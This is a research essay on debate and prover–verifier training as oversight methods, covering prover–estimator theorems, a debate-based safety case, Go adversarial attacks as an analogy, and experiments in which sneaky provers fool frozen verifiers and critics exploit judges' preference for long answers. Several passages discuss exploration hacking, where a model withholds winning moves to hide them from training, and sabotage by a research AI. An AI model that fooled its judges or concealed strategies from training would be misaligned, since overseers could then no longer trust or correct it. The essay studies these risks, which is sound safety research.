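*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument for it into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice chooses a subclaim to debate further and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, Bob gives new probabilities, and the process repeats until a human can judge what remains.

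In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicted whether Bob's earlier probability was higher or lower than the one his new estimates imply, and loses if she got the direction wrong. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% probability of being true, while maintaining that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so she can't do better than chance at predicting whether a given 90% is too high or too low, and on average she no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw.

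The theorem requires two conditions, provability and stability. Provability means that a single prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that comes up. Stability concerns how much the chance of error grows from the subclaims to the answer. Suppose four of six studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. If just one of those four is wrong, her claim is false. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, her claim is false 20% of the time. The chance of error has grown by a factor of four, so the stability parameter ρ is 4. A mathematical proof may be much less stable, since it can fail if any one of its many steps is wrong.

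If both conditions hold, an honest prover earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. No estimator can push the average below this, however much computing power it has. If the conditions fail, an honest prover may lose despite being right, but a dishonest one still gains no advantage against a good enough estimator. For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

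(share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator is large enough. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error that came from the definition of stability, and the revision of July 2026 corrects it.

Here the prover has to commit first, the opposite of the order that Anil and colleagues recommend. The honest prover loses nothing by committing first, because it wins against every estimator. But the estimator in the proof is a response to one particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover during training, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response.

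### What the bound of 1 − 5ε means

By the second theorem, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every sufficiently close Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover leads. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε, which also appears in the theorem's conditions.

Let u be the honest payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1), and let γ be the share of questions that the equilibrium prover gets wrong. Let α be the most that either player could gain by changing its policy. The estimator could hold this prover to (1 − γ)u + η, so the prover's actual payoff is at most α higher. By switching to honest play, the prover could earn at least (1 − 2ε)u, where the 2ε allows for questions on which the two conditions fail. Switching gains at most α, so

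γ ≤ 2ε + η/u + 2α/u

The theorem sets η to εu and requires α to be below εu. The three terms then add up to less than 5ε.

A tighter guarantee therefore requires a closer equilibrium and more reliable assumptions. The table uses three splits and ρ = 4, as in the drug-studies example, which makes the honest payoff 1/256. The protocol's payoffs run from about −1 to 1, so the third column halves them to match the 0-to-1 scale.

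| ε | Correct answers guaranteed | Gain from switching must be below | Each condition may fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 0% | 0.0004 | 1 in 1,280 questions |
| 0.1 | More than 50% | 0.0002 | 1 in 2,560 questions |
| 0.02 | More than 90% | 0.00004 | 1 in 12,800 questions |
| 0.01 | More than 95% | 0.00002 | 1 in 25,600 questions |

At ε = 0.2 the bound guarantees nothing, and at 0.1 it guarantees no more accuracy than a coin flip if half the answers are yes. The requirements also tighten very quickly as the argument gets deeper. With ten splits instead of three, a 95% guarantee requires an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than about one billionth. A better proof might need less, but this theorem guarantees nothing about a debater that is merely hard to beat.

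The estimator may also have to be enormous. The theorem limits its size to a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question in bits. For six subclaims and the values in the last row of the table, this is about 10^16 steps per bit of the question, before multiplying by the constant, and each step may run the prover. A smaller estimator might be good enough in practice, but the proof gives no way to train even the large one, because the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every stage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure.

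### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. If the prover cannot find stable arguments whose parts it can answer, its payoff at equilibrium falls below a known threshold. If it succeeds, the payoff stays above the threshold and the bound of 1 − 5ε applies.

This would be useful because nobody would need to know the right answers. But a payoff above the threshold indicates an honest prover only if the estimator is already close to a best response. With the values in the table, an honest prover earns about 0.004 on the protocol's scale. If the estimator falls 0.004 short of its best response, a prover that is wrong every time could earn as much.

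A payoff this small would also be hard to measure. If the results of single debates have a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the average to within a tenth of the honest payoff takes about 1.6 million debates.

Developers could test the estimator by freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator against it. A falling payoff would show that the earlier figure was too high. A steady payoff would be more reassuring, but like a failed attack on a frozen Go program, it would not rule out a better estimator that this training did not find.

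### From training to equilibrium in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. They choose a setting in which a few wrong answers would not be disastrous, so debate training only has to keep the error rate low. Their argument requires training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. They argue in three steps that training reaches this equilibrium.

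The first step is to show that two models with realistic computing power can be in such an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues, who had prover–estimator debate in mind, expect a mathematical proof to show this. However, they list as an open question whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters for that protocol.

Next, developers have to show that training has converged to a local equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing slightly. Buhl and colleagues suggest using two observations as evidence, that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. This is the easiest of the three steps to support, but a larger change to one of the models could still win.

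The third step has to close that gap by showing that the local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. It has three parts:

- Training must be able to find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. Fast algorithms exist for leader–follower games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that, and Buhl and colleagues call this "weak evidence".
- The main danger must be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful moves so that training will not reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he wants to keep from humans. The view that this is the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and the space for evidence in their diagram is blank.
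- Developers must rule out exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to do this reliably and call it "a major gap in our current sketch".

Training could also get stuck without any model holding back on purpose. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good evidence against this possibility. Some of the tests they propose for exploration hacking might detect both problems. One is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. Another is to have a trusted model choose the best of many attempts, which would show whether more computing power leads to better moves. They conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

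### Learning what convinces the judge

The theorems about optimal debate assume that the debaters know how to win whenever a winning strategy exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing the judge's rule. In each round, the Proposer gives an answer, the Proposer and Responder exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters learn from the verdicts but never see the correct answers.

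One of their examples shows how a false answer can keep winning. The same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the Proposer can use a valid or an invalid argument. The judge gives the right verdict on the valid argument whatever the Responder replies, but follows the Responder on the invalid one. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, there is a one-in-four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the invalid argument, wins, and never has a reason to change. Over T rounds, the Proposer on average gives at least T/4 wrong answers but loses no more than 1.5 rounds.

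This Responder counts as optimal if its goal is to minimise its worst-case losses. A Proposer with the right answer and the valid argument beats every Responder in every round, so all Responders are equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the Responder on regret, which here counts only the losses it could have avoided. The best Responder then contradicts the Proposer every time, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

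Adversarial debaters can fail even with this improved goal. In another example, two debaters who minimise their worst-case regret give T/2 wrong answers over T rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The Proposer does not know the answer to one question, but the judge always reveals it. On all the others, the Proposer knows the answer but has to guess which argument the judge will accept, and a good Responder makes it lose half the time. Its worst case is therefore at least T/2 losses. Guessing randomly on the question it cannot answer does not make that worst case worse, so a Proposer can be optimal by this measure and still be wrong half the time if only that question comes up.

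The example shows that two debaters can both meet a reasonable adversarial goal without learning the truth. It doesn't show that adversarial training usually goes wrong, because a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would avoid this failure. Lechner and colleagues see the example as a reason to investigate cooperative training. However, their cooperative debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and debate is meant for situations where developers can't assume that goal. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but worried that they would agree on consistent-sounding lies.

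Wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage, even when the debaters cooperate. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a learning problem in which debaters need make at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 20, each wrong verdict may cause on the order of 20 wrong answers. The error rate in debate may therefore stay well above the share of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, a good method's error rate eventually approaches the share of wrong labels. A matching upper limit of 16 × k × d expected mistakes applies only to cooperative debaters who choose partly at random.

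These are worst-case results about constructed problems, and language models start with a lot of knowledge about how people judge arguments. We don't yet know how often real judges and questions resemble the bad cases.

### Convergence with a perfect search for replies

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) obtains much more encouraging results by making a stronger assumption. It treats debate as a repeated game with fixed rewards, in which every possible text is an action. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the single best action throughout. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret falls toward zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

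With 1,000-bit responses, there are N = 2^1000 possible actions, too many to compare one by one. Chen and colleagues therefore give each player an optimisation oracle, an imaginary device that instantly finds the action that would have done best against the opponent's play so far. Even with an exact oracle, the regret of any efficient method grows with √N in the worst case. But if the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √(T × ln N). Ignoring the constant, reaching an average regret of 0.01 with 1,000-bit responses would take about seven million rounds.

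As in fictitious play, the guarantee applies to the average of all rounds, but developers normally deploy the latest version of a model. Lechner and colleagues point out that the debaters in this setting never have to learn the judge's rule. The theory also assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct. Most importantly, the oracle always finds the best response. A language model can search for good replies, but the regret bound does not apply to a model that consistently misses the best one.

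## Whether the Go evidence carries over to debate and prover–verifier training

KataGo consistently missed the best reply to an attack on its rings, and millions of self-play games did not correct the error. Whether this tells us anything about trained debaters and provers depends on an argument by analogy:

1. Go is an unusually favourable game for training agents that are hard to exploit. The reward is exact, a player never has more than 362 legal moves, one side's gain is the other's loss, and programs train on tens of millions of games.
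2. Self-play in Go still left weaknesses that adversaries could exploit for a small share of the original training compute.
3. Debate is less favourable, because debaters have far more possible moves and a fallible judge sets the reward.
4. So if debate training has levelled off, this alone is no reason to presume that it has reached an equilibrium.

Trained debaters may well be close to equilibrium, but anyone who relies on this needs further evidence.

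### Whether Go is the easier case

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because defence ought to work there. The programs play far better than any human, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attack, since perfect play also resists attack. FAR AI's researchers also expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, and they write in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that search should make them harder to exploit than a neural network alone.

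In other respects, Go favours the attacker. Every game starts from the same empty board, so an adversary that can steer play toward one weakness can win nearly every game. Debaters usually do not choose the question, and a trick that works only on medical statistics is useless in a debate about history. A Go adversary also has more than 100 moves to prepare its trap, while a debate may be over in two turns. We should therefore not expect debaters to produce figures like KataGo's 0.47 unless they find a trick that sways the judge on any question.

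The claim that self-play left exploitable weaknesses is well supported, but people disagree about how much it adds to what was already known. Some multi-agent systems researchers found the Go result unsurprising because textbooks in their field already taught that plain self-play can produce exploitable policies. Rudolph and colleagues, however, call self-play's failure in games with hidden information "putative", and their well-regularised agents came fairly close to equilibrium in small games.

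Neither view settles whether the Go evidence carries over to debate. The textbook problem with self-play is mainly that it can cycle, whereas KataGo's problem was that it had seen too few threatened rings of stones. Averaging or regularisation can stop cycles, but neither would supply debaters with arguments that they never encounter in training.

Debate has more possible moves than Go, but most possible texts are nonsense. The number of moves matters less than how many kinds of misleading argument exist and whether learning to refute one kind helps with the others. KataGo had to learn to defend against different rings more or less one at a time. Language models might generalise better, because they are trained on a great deal of human argument before debate training starts.

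### Three kinds of blind spot

The fallible judge is a different sort of problem, because a flaw in the judge can make debaters dishonest at equilibrium rather than keep them from reaching it.

| Who has the blind spot | What happens to a false answer | Effect of further training | Counterpart in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debater | It wins because this debater misses a refutation that the other would have found | Losses push the debater to learn the refutation | KataGo losing to the cyclic adversary |
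| Both debaters | Neither refutes it | No loss exposes the error | Two copies of KataGo that both rate a threatened ring as safe |
| The judge | It wins even against a correct refutation | Training rewards it | An adversary that dragged games out to the move limit, where the software scored unfinished boards |

The KataGo result is mainly evidence about blind spots that both debaters share. Self-play preserved the error about rings because both copies of KataGo made it. A separately trained adversary then exploited the error without sharing it. The result is much weaker evidence about judges, because Go games are scored correctly under the rules, and KataGo lost under that scoring.

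A prover–verifier game has only one persuader, so no opponent refutes a false proof. The verifier is a player whose verdict also sets the prover's reward. A blind spot therefore weakens the verifier as both player and judge, and the verifier is the closest counterpart to KataGo.

### A shared error that self-play leaves alone

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right result 99% of the time for ill and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive is probably not ill. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill but wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so only about 9% of the people who test positive are ill.

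Suppose two copies of a model debate questions like this one. Both fail to notice the same false inference, that a test with 99% accuracy must be right about 99% of its positive results. The judge also finds this inference convincing, but would accept the head count above if a debater presented it. The table gives invented win rates for a debater whose opponent answers yes and uses the false inference.

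| Debater's policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Answer yes, using the false step | 50% |
| Answer no, without the head count | 20% |
| Answer no, with the head count | 95% |

Early in training the copies may sometimes answer no, but they usually lose when they do, so they learn to answer yes. Each copy then wins half its debates, and answering no slightly more often would lower its score. The win rate is stable, so training looks finished, but the copies get every question of this type wrong.

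To escape, a debater has to change its answer and produce the head count in the same debate. If it answers "no" 1% of the time, and gives the head count in one of every 1,000 such debates, the winning combination comes up once in 100,000 debates. It wins only 20% of the other 999, so training makes it answer "no" even less often.

If these questions make up 4% of the total and the copies debate all others perfectly, a debater that had learned the head count would win 51.8% of its debates. The copies' exploitability is at least 0.018, far less than KataGo's, even though they are wrong about a whole class of questions.

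A shared error can also do more damage in debate than in Go. Exploiting KataGo's weakness with rings took a long series of moves that both copies rated as bad, so the weakness rarely affected games between them. In debate, the false step about the test is rewarded immediately, so training makes it more common.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out that a stable win rate may only mean that both sides are changing together, so they match debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. This can detect continued learning or cycling, but it would not reveal an error that every version makes, because none of them would exploit it. KataGo's rating games failed to reveal its problem with rings for the same reason.

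The debate format affects how often the winning argument comes up. Kenton and colleagues have one player propose a solution and the other criticise it, and the critic scores when the judge rejects the solution. A critic would need only the head count and would not also have to change its own answer. If it tried the head count in one of every 1,000 critiques, the winning argument would come up 100 times as often as in the symmetrical debate. A dedicated critic is therefore more promising, though one that runs on the same network as the proposer may still hardly ever try the head count.

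### Choosing which step to check at random

A debate can also be set up so that nobody has to recognise the false step before choosing it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have Bob pick the next step at random. In the earlier example of the six drug studies, Bob can pick one of Alice's four this way. If her claim is false, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error.

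If Alice instead listed 50 of 99 studies, a single error would overturn her majority, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob win immediately if he shows that her claim depends too heavily on individual steps. For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates the best lottery odds from the rule that connects the steps to the conclusion.

If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false step each time the argument splits, and it splits d times, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this minimum is 1/64, and at that rate it would take 191 debates to be 95% sure of catching a false answer. With ten splits, it would take about 3.1 million. Li and colleagues prove that the work required must grow at this rate for any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

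The strongest reply to the worry about shared blind spots is that honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does, so the guarantee doesn't depend on training finding a particular pair of policies. A simple program could even play Bob's part, because the lottery doesn't require judging which steps are true.

However, the lottery only brings the false step before the judge, who must still recognize that it is false. In the medical example, the judge would have to decide unaided whether a test with 99% accuracy is right about 99% of positive results, and would probably wrongly say yes. The proof assumes that the judge answers all such final questions correctly and that there is a reliable rule for deriving the conclusion from the steps. The protocol removes the need for a debater who can locate the error, but it requires a better judge.

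### Debaters may never face an attacker

After training, a self-play agent may face opponents that behave very differently from the copies it trained against. MacQueen and Wright describe this as the drawback of self-play in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Debate may seem exempt from this problem because users need only the opening answer, and nobody has to give outsiders a frozen debater to train against.

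But training can itself produce the attack, without any outside attacker. FAR AI's researchers divide most alignment proposals into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems that train or check it. If a helper's verdict determines the main system's reward, the main system can score well by fooling the helper, and ordinary training will reinforce this. The researchers rate the risk of this as high for debate and similar methods, and as low to medium for imitation of human examples, where the aim is only to match the data. They describe these ratings as subjective.

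The resemblance to the Go attack is closest when one part of the system is frozen. Kenton and colleagues keep the judge fixed while the debaters learn, which puts the judge in KataGo's position and the debaters in the adversary's. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. When two debaters learn together, each keeps changing, so neither gets the long search against a fixed opponent that the Go adversaries needed.

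### Rare failures may be acceptable

An adversary that wins most games against KataGo shows that the program fails in the worst case, but debate may need only a low average error rate. FAR AI's researchers would consider a system robust enough if its failures could not cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

Buhl and colleagues build their safety case around tolerating a low rate of errors. Their AI system does research in an offline datacentre, for example for 12 hours at a time, and developers reset the datacentre after each run. During use, the system continues to train on debates about its actions. Sabotage would require some minimum number of bad actions within one run, so a low enough error rate should prevent it.

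Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, the model makes about ten per run and practically never reaches 50. But blind spots produce clustered errors. If the 1% consists of every action that relies on one kind of statistical argument, the model will make all 50 errors in a project that needs 50 such arguments. Buhl and colleagues guard against this partly by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. They still need a limit on the number of errors, and that limit depends on debate training getting close to equilibrium.

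A low error rate also depends on what the debaters have learned to refute. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points if it goes unanswered, and lowers it by 45 points if the opponent refutes it. On average, lying then improves the debater's chance of winning if the opponent refutes fewer than 40% of such lies. Even an opponent that is excellent at refuting other lies does not deter a lie it has never learned to refute.

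### Truth may be easier to defend than falsehood

Debate assumes that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Go has no equivalent assumption, because neither colour represents the truth. If the assumption holds for most questions, honest answers have an advantage even in debates unlike those in training, and learning will tend toward honesty. This is probably the best reason to expect debate to turn out better than Go.

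However, an easy defence only helps a debater that finds it. KataGo lost its rings of stones even though they were easy to save. In the medical example, a short head count is enough to defend the correct answer, but a debater that gives the correct answer without the count loses four times out of five.

The assumption therefore has to hold for the debaters that training actually produces. They must learn refutations faster than they discover lies that work. Knowledge from human texts will help with familiar fallacies, and a large language model would probably not make a mistake as well known as the one about the test. But both copies share any gaps in that knowledge. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), small language models trained under prover–estimator rules did not reach the honest equilibrium.

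### Verifiers can learn from their mistakes

KataGo could not adapt while the adversary trained against it, whereas a verifier in a prover–verifier game keeps learning. None of the Go adversaries faced a program that kept learning during the attack, so the Go evidence does not show how much continued learning would help the verifier.

A verifier can adapt only if it finds out that it was wrong. In Go, the final score reveals this when KataGo loses a ring of stones and then the game. In ordinary training on human feedback, people can mark the outputs that fooled the reward model, so exploits may mainly increase the amount of feedback needed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the concern that the main system might find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or might learn to fool the people as well.

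Debate is meant for questions that people cannot judge unaided, so nobody can directly correct the judge's errors on them. A judge that learned from its own verdicts would only reinforce those errors. Developers can train a verifier on questions with known answers, but what it learns must then carry over to harder questions and to the tricks that provers invent for them. KataGo had trouble carrying over what it learned from one shape of ring to another, which is a much smaller step.

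### Guarantees on exploration

Buhl and colleagues hope to rule out exploration hacking with evidence that debaters are not missing large rewards from untried strategies. With such a guarantee, developers would not need to define or detect scheming, the hidden pursuit of other goals. Their ideas include training a separate model to predict how much more a debater could gain by exploring, and analysing the network's weights for signs that more training data would greatly change its reward. They strongly expect to need new methods for examining the inside of models.

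KataGo did not explore a winning strategy, though it had no motive to hide it, so a test that looked only for deliberate avoidance would miss this kind of failure. Predictions based on past progress could also mislead. The cyclic adversary improved abruptly after a long flat stretch in training, and a model that had learned from that stretch would probably not have predicted the improvement.

They also suggest looking for contexts in which a model would answer differently. This might work well on the medical example. If asked directly, the model that answers yes in debates might correctly calculate how many healthy people among 100,000 would test positive. The contradiction would show that it has the knowledge to refute its own argument but does not use it.

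### Observations for and against the carry-over

Experiments on debaters could replace much of the argument by analogy.

| Experiment | Result that supports the carry-over | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the trained debaters and train new opponents against them | A new opponent wins far more often than a copy would, at a small share of the original cost, by using false answers that people could refute | Opponents from several starting points gain little, although the same method beats less well-trained debaters |
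| Teach two copies to overlook one kind of false step, then start debate training | The error persists or spreads while the win rate stays stable | One copy discovers the refutation and the error disappears |
| Train debaters to refute one version of a false argument | Slightly different versions still win | The debaters also refute versions they have never met |

The results would be hard to interpret without a separate test of the judge. Researchers could take debates in which a false answer won and add a correct refutation written by an expert. If the judge changes its verdict, the losing debater had missed a winning argument, much as KataGo missed moves that would have saved its ring-shaped groups. If the judge still accepts the false answer, the problem is in the judge, and bringing the debaters closer to equilibrium would not help.

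## What has been found when debaters and verifiers were trained and attacked

Researchers have trained new provers to fool frozen verifiers, which is close to what the Go researchers did to KataGo. Published debate experiments mostly measure other things, such as whether the debaters' answers are correct and whether training has levelled off.

### New provers against frozen verifiers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained provers and verifiers from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. They prompted one prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

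In each round of training, the verifier first learned from solutions written by the original prover and by the provers of earlier rounds. The team then froze the verifier and trained the prover against it. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only the collected solutions carried over.

The sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions. The verifiers may have become harder to fool, but the prover's two roles also shared a network, so learning one could have slowed learning the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained fresh provers that played only the sneaky role. These provers trained against verifiers that were already trained and frozen, and had taken no part in the verifiers' own training.

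The team ran three attacks with different rewards. The first used the same reward as the main training, which prioritized convincing the verifier. The second prioritized giving a wrong answer. The third rewarded any solution that the verifier scored highly, right or wrong. The first two attacks counted as successful when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

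| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after round 0 within 8,000 training steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

Size here means pretraining compute. The results for the smallest and largest verifiers come from the main training, not the separate attacks.

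The result for verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size is the most encouraging in this literature. The attackers were far larger than the verifiers they attacked, whereas the Go adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, and two of the three attacks used rewards that the verifiers had not faced in training. But 8,000 training steps may have been too few, since the cyclic adversary in Go improved only after a long period without progress. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and recommend adding established methods for attacking language models. They also measure the attacks in training steps rather than as a share of the verifier's compute, so their figures can't be compared with the percentages for Go.

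The equal-sized verifiers failed even though two equal copies of KataGo did not exploit each other's blind spots. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to it. Unlike KataGo's copies, the sneaky prover is also rewarded based on known answers, so training reinforces a wrong solution that the verifier accepts even if the prover could not have found the error itself. The team does not rule out poorly chosen training settings as another explanation.

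Robustness to one attack did not always carry over to others. In a variant of the experiment, verifiers were trained only against provers with the third reward. They became harder for such provers to fool, but became more resistant to the other two attacks only in some cases. The defended Go programs had a similar problem with new kinds of rings.

The team also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Over the rounds, their accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's, although the fall was measured in a pilot study with design flaws. Training that makes a verifier robust may therefore also produce a prover better at misleading people. Developers would have to keep the helpful and sneaky roles separate when they use the model.

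### Optimised messages and a separate solver

An attacker can also optimise each message directly instead of training a prover. Anil and colleagues did this against frozen verifiers on two algorithmic tasks, and the verifiers still gave reliable answers. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, so training against an adversary helped. But the tasks were much simpler than written mathematics. When the proof is the location of a blue plus sign, the verifier can check that location, and a prover has few ways to mislead it.

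Training a model to write solutions that a verifier can check may lower its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by splitting the prover in two. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and its weights are then frozen. A translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

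The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained by a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3%. All three started from a fairly weak 7-billion-parameter model that got 9.6%. Kim and Lee suggest that the prover may also have scored lower because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

These results remove one practical objection to prover–verifier training, but they provide little evidence of how hard the verifier is to fool. Training ran for only two rounds. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second, which suggests the first had made the verifier more robust. Kim and Lee report no separate attack on the final verifier and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

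### Debate with a weaker judge

Early work on training debaters assigned them fixed sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate questions with two possible answers about a long text. The judge became more accurate, but each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could not show whether training makes a model choose honest answers.

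Kenton and colleagues trained one network from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic in debates over competition-style maths problems. The proposer chose its own answer. A weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The team used the known correct answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model.

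| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The gain is small, and the figures are less certain than they look because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The team also ran the correct-answer training only once.

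The difference after the peak matters more, because developers could not tell when to stop training if the questions had no known answers. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the proposer kept its peak accuracy.

Training without a critic also successfully attacked a frozen judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the proposer's solutions contained the same type of manipulation, whatever the problem. So a language model can find a trick that sways a judge on nearly any question, much as the Go adversary could steer almost any game toward a ring. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did.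 They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while different problems require different mathematical skills.

Accuracy does not measure distance from equilibrium. Debaters at an exact equilibrium could still score below 77.3% because the judge makes mistakes, and debaters far from equilibrium could answer these problems well but have weaknesses that only an unusual opponent would expose.

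In one experiment, training did overcome a bad starting point. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, and in some runs also told the critic to push the judge toward the wrong verdict. The proposer began with much lower accuracy but eventually reached about the same peak as usual. With a weakened judge, however, a critic given that instruction kept inventing errors throughout training. Training can also override a prompt instruction relatively easily, so a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct. Kenton and colleagues leave testing such a model to future work.

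### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic began writing much longer responses and soon won on almost every problem. It won by exploiting the judge's preference for longer responses, not by finding more errors. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. This kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error.

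More training would not have stopped the critic's long responses, because it would have brought the debaters closer to an equilibrium in which the judge rejects correct solutions. The word limit worked because it changed the rules of the game.

Some exploitation continued under the limit. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, because it was rewarded for votes against the proposer. Its objections then included quibbles about the problem's wording, which occasionally won some of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

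The weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict, was much easier to sway. When the proposer could reply to the critique, debate under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as ordinary debate under the standard judge. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing well.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used smaller open models and easier maths problems. Its critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, which is possible because correct solutions earn more reward on average as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepted 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a correct solution would still have five times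 the expected reward of a wrong one.

Several differences could explain why exploitation got worse in one experiment and stayed limited in the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the smaller model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why its developers restricted how long it could reason. Their own experiment used harder problems, stronger models and tighter limits on the critic. The critic had the last word in both experiments, so turn order alone does not explain the difference.

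Designing rewards to fit a theory's assumptions does not guarantee a good outcome either. Guan and Hou did this and used questions with checkable answers, but their models still failed to reach the honest equilibrium of prover–estimator debate.

### What a match between neighbouring checkpoints can detect

To find out when learning stopped, Kenton and colleagues matched each saved version of the proposer against critics saved at the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% later. The proposer improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After those points, neither made consistent progress, and the team saw no clear cycling.

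Any improvement in such a match gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a later critic scores 4 percentage points higher than the current one against the current proposer, the current pair's exploitability is at least 0.02, because exploitability averages the gains in the two roles. If the later critic does no better, the bound is zero.

A bound of zero from this test is weak evidence, mainly because the later critic trained against a proposer that kept changing and probably inherited most of the current critic's blind spots. Using only 5% of the training run's compute is a smaller problem, since some of the attacks on KataGo succeeded with less.

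A fresh adversary with different starting weights would avoid both problems. Kenton and colleagues report no such attack on the trained debaters in the main text or the methods appendices.

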